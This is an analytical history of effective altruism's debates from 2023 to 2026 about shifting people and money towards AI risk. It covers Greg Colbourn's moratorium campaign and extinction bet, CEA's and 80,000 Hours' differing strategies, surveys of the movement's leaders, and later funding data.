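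The 90% figure remains untested because it applies to an AI that can outwit humanity, and nobody has built one. Survival so far counts a little against the people who expected disaster soonest. Someone who gave catastrophe a 50% chance of happening by now gave survival about half the probability that someone who put the risk at 1% did. But we can learn very little from survival so far about what a superhuman system would do.

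No one has tested a moratorium either. The UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023 but imposed no limits. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence has almost 65,000 signatures, less than a thousandth of the 100 million people Colbourn wanted. Miller's backlash has also been slow to develop. Americans worry about AI more than they did, but few base their vote on it, and AI companies have not lacked money or staff. The modest delay and the proposed limits of November 2026 came from the heads of AI companies, who still reject a full stop.

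### Colbourn's later course

Colbourn kept campaigning. In July 2023 he invited people working on a moratorium to stay at CEEALAR. An October post calling for a global stop drew 85 comments, far more than "AGI rising" received.

Colbourn also bet on his beliefs, on terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Vasco Grilo, a donor who favours animal welfare, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn expected AGI within five years, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Commenters told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He replied that he had no stable income to borrow against, and that he mainly wanted to show he meant what he said. In *Another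 End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Caplan announced a similar bet with Colbourn.

Colbourn later gave $180,000 to PauseAI's American and global organisations. He called such campaigns pretty much the only way to survive the next five to ten years, a much longer deadline than the "matter of months" given in 2023. When other users objected, he admitted that the claim was too hyperbolic for the Forum, but said he was about 80% sure of it. He also decided to step down as CEEALAR's director to spend more time on stopping AGI.

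In January 2026 Colbourn made a better argument. He thought people should plan around the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the usual 50%, because preparing too late could be fatal. He put that year at 2026, based on public forecasting sites. One critic objected that the forecasts relied on tests such as exam questions and an old video game, which a system could pass without being dangerous. Colbourn added a step he had left out, that an AGI would automate AI research and so lead to something far more capable. Another critic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000. Progress in 2026 has made that level of confidence very hard to defend. The new argument holds if there is a real chance of catastrophe, even if one isn't imminent. Like the old argument, it leaves open whether a campaign for a treaty is the best response.

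By then Colbourn was falling out with the movement he had tried to mobilise. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026), abrahamrowe worried that money from Anthropic's staff would corrupt effective altruism as FTX's had. Colbourn replied that Anthropic was far worse than FTX because it was putting the whole world at risk. He has urged its employees to resign and no longer considers himself an effective altruist. His X profile, as he quotes it, reads "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)."

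## Should effective altruism have moved its people and money to AI risk?

On 14 May 2023 Chris Leong wrote on the Forum that many people in effective altruism were "considering an AI safety pivot". CEA was looking for a new executive director and was open to a very different strategy. In *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI*, Leong (2023) proposed a much smaller change than a pivot. CEA would add a course, talks and debates to help people in every cause work out what AI meant for them. A global health donor, for example, might ask whether to favour work with quick results, such as distributing malaria nets, over slower work, such as promoting economic growth. Leong also wanted to give sceptics a hearing, including those who thought AI was a bubble.

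The post got only 4 karma, but Jason, the commenter who had defended weighted voting, responded with a good case against giving CEA this job. He argued that what CEA does affects whether people feel the movement values their work. A course that asked whether AI made global health work "irrelevant" would drive some of them away, while a new organisation could run the same course without doing so. Jason added that most members opposed splitting the movement by cause, and that keeping it whole required its central bodies to reflect a rough balance of what members cared about. Leong answered that helping people think clearly mattered more than belonging, though some of the topics could have been better worded.

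Colbourn, who saw AI as a global emergency, told Leong that CEA should support a moratorium. Jason wanted a moratorium too, but thought CEA should play as small a part in it as possible, because opponents would only have to remind politicians and voters of CEA's links to Bankman-Fried. Colbourn conceded the point and suggested Open Philanthropy or Rethink Priorities instead.

Two weeks later Edo Arad's *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* distinguished a community that exists to bring people into the top causes from one that helps its members apply the movement's principles wherever they are. Arad thought the movement leaned towards being cause-first, perhaps rightly, but risked locking in its existing causes.

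### Koehler's modest shift

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of the movement, made the fuller argument on 24 June in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (Koehler, 2023). Koehler compared two ways of recruiting. Field-building brings people into one cause, such as AI safety, without asking them to adopt effective altruism. Principles-first community building recruits people to the movement's general ideas and lets them choose a cause later.

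Koehler thought some of the reasons for moving towards field-building were strong. AI safety had become mainstream, which made it easier to recruit for, and many effective altruists now had enough expertise to work on it directly. If people had good grounds for thinking that one problem mattered most, they had less need for a community that kept searching for others. And if a catastrophe might be close, general community building would take too long to help. But this last reason supports field-building only for AI safety.

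Koehler gave less weight to FTX. She doubted that the public thought as badly of effective altruism as its members feared, and she suspected that a movement to prevent pandemics would attract people like Bankman-Fried about as easily. Holden Karnofsky had complained that putting malaria, animals and AI under one label confused people and made the movement "punchable". Koehler replied that comparing causes was much of what made effective altruism interesting.

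She worried most that people inside a separate field find it hard to ask whether the whole field is a good idea. New and strange problems would also get less attention. Many members of the movement are willing to change cause, so people can keep moving to the most important one. Splitting the movement would make that harder, so any mistake in how people were first divided would last longer. She favoured a modest shift but was not very confident about it.

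In the comments, a researcher called jackva supported her main worry, arguing that an organisation devoted to one cause will rarely announce that the cause has become less important, because it has to raise money. Jaime Sevilla, who led the AI research group Epoch, wanted more work on concrete problems, because people who discuss effective altruism in the abstract can easily fool themselves into thinking they are doing good. These are good reasons for most people to work on something specific and for some to keep comparing causes.

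### The 18-year-old and the ten-year window

MacAskill commented on 7 July that the choice depended on how long it would be until AI transformed the world. He thought a movement specific to AI safety looked better if it would take less than ten years, and he preferred a principles-first one if it would take more than thirty. Over decades, priorities would change, a wider range of skills would become useful, and recruits would recruit others. A movement that doubles every five years, for example, is four times as big after ten years and 64 times as big after thirty. But an AI safety movement can also grow by recruitment, and MacAskill said he had not worked out how the two compared.

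He took forecasts of AI within a decade seriously but thought long timelines still deserved significant weight. He therefore suggested preparing for both and paying less attention to the timelines in between. Some people could work only on AI and others only on general effective altruism, or the same people could spend ten years on AI and then reconsider.

His best example was an 18-year-old student, who would need at least five years to contribute meaningfully to AI safety unless they were exceptional. If the critical period is the next ten years, the student would miss half of it.

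The student may lose more than half of their useful working time. Suppose the decisive moment is equally likely to come at any point in those ten years. Someone who is ready now can expect five years of work. The student has a 50% chance of being too late and otherwise gets two and a half years on average, so they can expect one and a quarter years, a quarter as much. For somebody who thinks timelines are short, this is a strong reason to recruit experienced people before students. Leong objected, correctly, that an 18-year-old can organise a petition or a protest straight away, but the estimate of five years' preparation was for people who want to do research or similar skilled work.

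Ben West, then CEA's interim head, agreed about students but doubted that adaptability mattered more when timelines were long. If only one year separated the first conscious language model from the moment when society's values became fixed, he argued, a general movement could get people to drop their other work and deal with the treatment of conscious machines. If there were a hundred years, an ordinary academic field would grow up around the subject and wouldn't need effective altruists.

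West and MacAskill were largely talking about different people. If AI arrives soon, existing members' willingness to change direction makes them more useful, while a teenager recruited today may be too late to help. Short timelines are therefore a reason to spend less on recruiting students to general effective altruism, but a poor reason to dismantle the existing community.

### What the movement's leaders wanted

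Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy had put the same question to a working group in March 2023. Its eight members, half of them from Open Philanthropy, met twice and filled in an anonymous survey. They rated how far the movement should rebalance its outreach, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant recruiting only through particular causes. Nearly everyone answered between 6 and 8, and one person answered 3. The group also agreed that CEA should try replacing one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI.

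A larger survey followed in August, ahead of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run or fund the movement's organisations. Of the 45 people invited, 41 responded. On average they wanted 47% of the movement's resources over the next five years to go to reducing existential risk from AI, and 65% to existential risks of all kinds. That would make AI by far the largest cause, but leave more than half of the resources for others. Respondents leaned slightly towards building particular fields over building effective altruism, with an average of 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and mostly opposed making all the main conferences about specific causes (3.1).

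The survey is weak evidence that the leaders were right, because their opinions were not very independent. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 of the invitees rated how far their organisation deferred to others in setting priorities, and the average was 4.4 out of 7 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for CEA. The leaders were also selected partly for their views, a problem that Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024, later admitted. If CEA uses such surveys to justify concentrating on existential risk, it will invite more people who work on it to the next gathering, and those people will answer the next survey.

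Ordinary members felt some pressure as well. One person who replied to Arad's post had moved from nuclear risk to AI partly because other effective altruists kept making them defend their choice of cause.

### CEA and 80,000 Hours choose differently

CEA's board had been willing to consider other directions when it hired Zach Robinson. In August 2024 he announced in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that he had decided against a pivot. He argued partly from his own career. A friend had spent years trying and failing to interest him in AI safety. Robinson took a job at Open Philanthropy because he liked its broad search for ways to help, worked on global health and farm animals, and came to take AI seriously after long conversations with people who shared his principles but not his priorities. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their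 main cause since joining the movement.

CEA's conferences, however, leaned towards existential risk. A third of the main-stage sessions in 2023 dealt with issues common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. CEA also followed the working group's advice and held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2024, but it dropped the theme for the following year. West (2024), in *Cause-Generality Is Hard If Some Causes Have Higher ROI*, explains why equal treatment is difficult. A general university group does more for AI safety than for global health, so if CEA supports every cause equally, it will spend too much on some or too little on others.

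80,000 Hours, by contrast, decided in March 2025 to focus more on AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that its website didn't convey the urgency. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs, though with a higher bar for including them. Bowerman called this a bet, and said that even so, not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

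The announcement got 228 karma, and a reply by a user called Rockwell got 185. Rockwell thought the new work was valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under another name, arguing that no newer organisation could quickly replace its thirteen years of articles, trust and search rankings. Rockwell added that if AGI was five years away, the world needed its nuclear and pandemic experts at their best, whether or not those experts believed the forecast. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation had considered a separate site and might still build one, but that its staff had limited time and ought to tell readers honestly what they believed.

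Fenwick's answer is a good defence of what the staff chose to work on, but a weaker one of narrowing the movement's best-known careers service, because people who arrive with no particular cause in mind are the most likely to change their plans. Another commenter, zdgroff, cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

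### Does AI make the other causes pointless?

In 2025 researchers at Rethink Priorities examined a more extreme argument they kept hearing, that AI would soon make work on anything else useless. One version holds that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve the other problems. Another holds that a badly behaved one will kill everybody, so the other problems won't matter. A third holds that AI will change the world so much that people should save their resources and wait.

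The researchers thought all three arguments were too hasty. A superintelligence might invent cheap cultured meat, but companies that profit from factory farming will have AI too, and an AI that does what most people want may simply make farming more efficient. A 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance that work on malaria or animals keeps its value. If AI is too unpredictable for anyone to plan a health project, it is also too unpredictable for much of today's AI safety work. Short-term projects would lose the least value. One commenter pointed out that a malaria net lasts about three years, so AGI in five years would not make it a worse purchase today.

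Another commenter replied that this missed the main argument for funding AI safety. Donors may agree that a malaria net is as useful as ever and still think the same money does more good if spent on AI safety. The researchers had deliberately not made that comparison.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the estimated risk of extinction. Suppose a malaria charity saves a life for every $5,000. A billion dollars then saves 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 of the world's population. Spending the billion on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 40,000, not counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can easily believe that a billion dollars would lower it by that much. Vasco Grilo's figure of one in ten million a year comes to about one in 500,000 over twenty years. On that estimate, even removing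 the risk completely would save only 16,000 people in expectation.

zdgroff had argued that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. By this calculation it doesn't, provided the risk is large and money can reduce it. But zdgroff also worried about "fanatical" reasoning, which accepts almost certain failure for a tiny chance of an enormous success, and here the calculation gives some support. At the break-even point, the billion dollars has a 39,999 in 40,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. The malaria charity will almost certainly save a great many people. A movement that is unsure how much to care about that difference has a good reason to fund both.

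### MacAskill's third way

By October 2025 MacAskill thought that recruitment had swung too far from effective altruism towards AI safety. Some people now thought effective altruism had served its purpose, and others wanted it to return to global health and animals. He proposed a "third way", in which the movement would also take on neglected problems of a world with AGI, such as AI-assisted coups, the moral status of AI systems, and the governance of space. He wanted perhaps 15% of members to work mainly on causes outside the established ones, rising to 30% or more, while others continued with AI safety, pandemics, poverty and animals.

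He reasoned that AI safety was no longer so neglected. It had its own training programmes, and some companies offered starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. The newer problems had hardly any specialists. He also returned to the student, now 20, who would need three years to become useful in AI safety and so would start in 2028. Some of the newer problems would still matter then, even if researchers had already succeeded or failed at making AI safe.

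This is the adaptability West had in mind. It makes a complete pivot in 2023 look worse, because an organisation built only for AI safety would have found such a change harder. But MacAskill admitted that the new areas had few organisations for people to join. One commenter also warned against moving people on too quickly, because charities need thousands of workers who stay with a problem long after it stops being intellectually exciting.

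### Where the money and people went

Funding did not shift towards AI risk at first. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that between 2022 and 2024, grants for global health fell by 9%, those for longtermist causes and existential risk by 13%, and those for animal welfare by 23%. FTX's money was still funding grants in 2022, so the fall in existential risk funding is weak evidence of how donors ranked the causes.

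The large increase in funding came later. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone, it committed about as much as in all of 2025. Some smaller funders had already concentrated on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future, went to AI.

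But funding for global health grew as well. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The 2023 debate had mostly been about what to take from other causes, but the largest funders turned out to have enough new money to expand both AI risk and global health.

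*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives a rough breakdown of the money that moved through the movement's funders and fundraising groups. The breakdown differs greatly from what the leaders had wanted three years earlier.

| Cause | Leaders' preferred share of resources, 2023 | Share of money moved, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existential or global catastrophic risks | 65% | about 30% |
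| Global health and other help for people now | 14% | about 50% |
| Animals | 12% | about 10% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the leaders were dividing people's time as well as money. AI safety also depends more on skilled people, while a malaria charity can spend large donations on nets. Still, the share for catastrophic risks was about 20% in 2024, so the money has been moving in the direction the leaders wanted.

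There is less good evidence on people. MacAskill reported that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. But Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026) reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that CEA's programmes grew by 20% to 25% in 2025 after two years of decline. So the principles-first approach could still attract people after AI safety had become a field of its own.

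Some of those people may have joined something less open-minded than it looked. hbesceli (2026), who worked at CEA for several years and for a time ran its grants to local groups, writes in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that CEA judged those groups largely by whether their members went on to jobs it considered valuable. This gave organisers a reason to steer people towards answers CEA had already reached. hbesceli argues that anyone whose real aim is to recruit for AI safety should do so openly. Six of the eight members of the 2023 working group likewise agreed that a significant part of the movement's outreach understated how far worries about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem.
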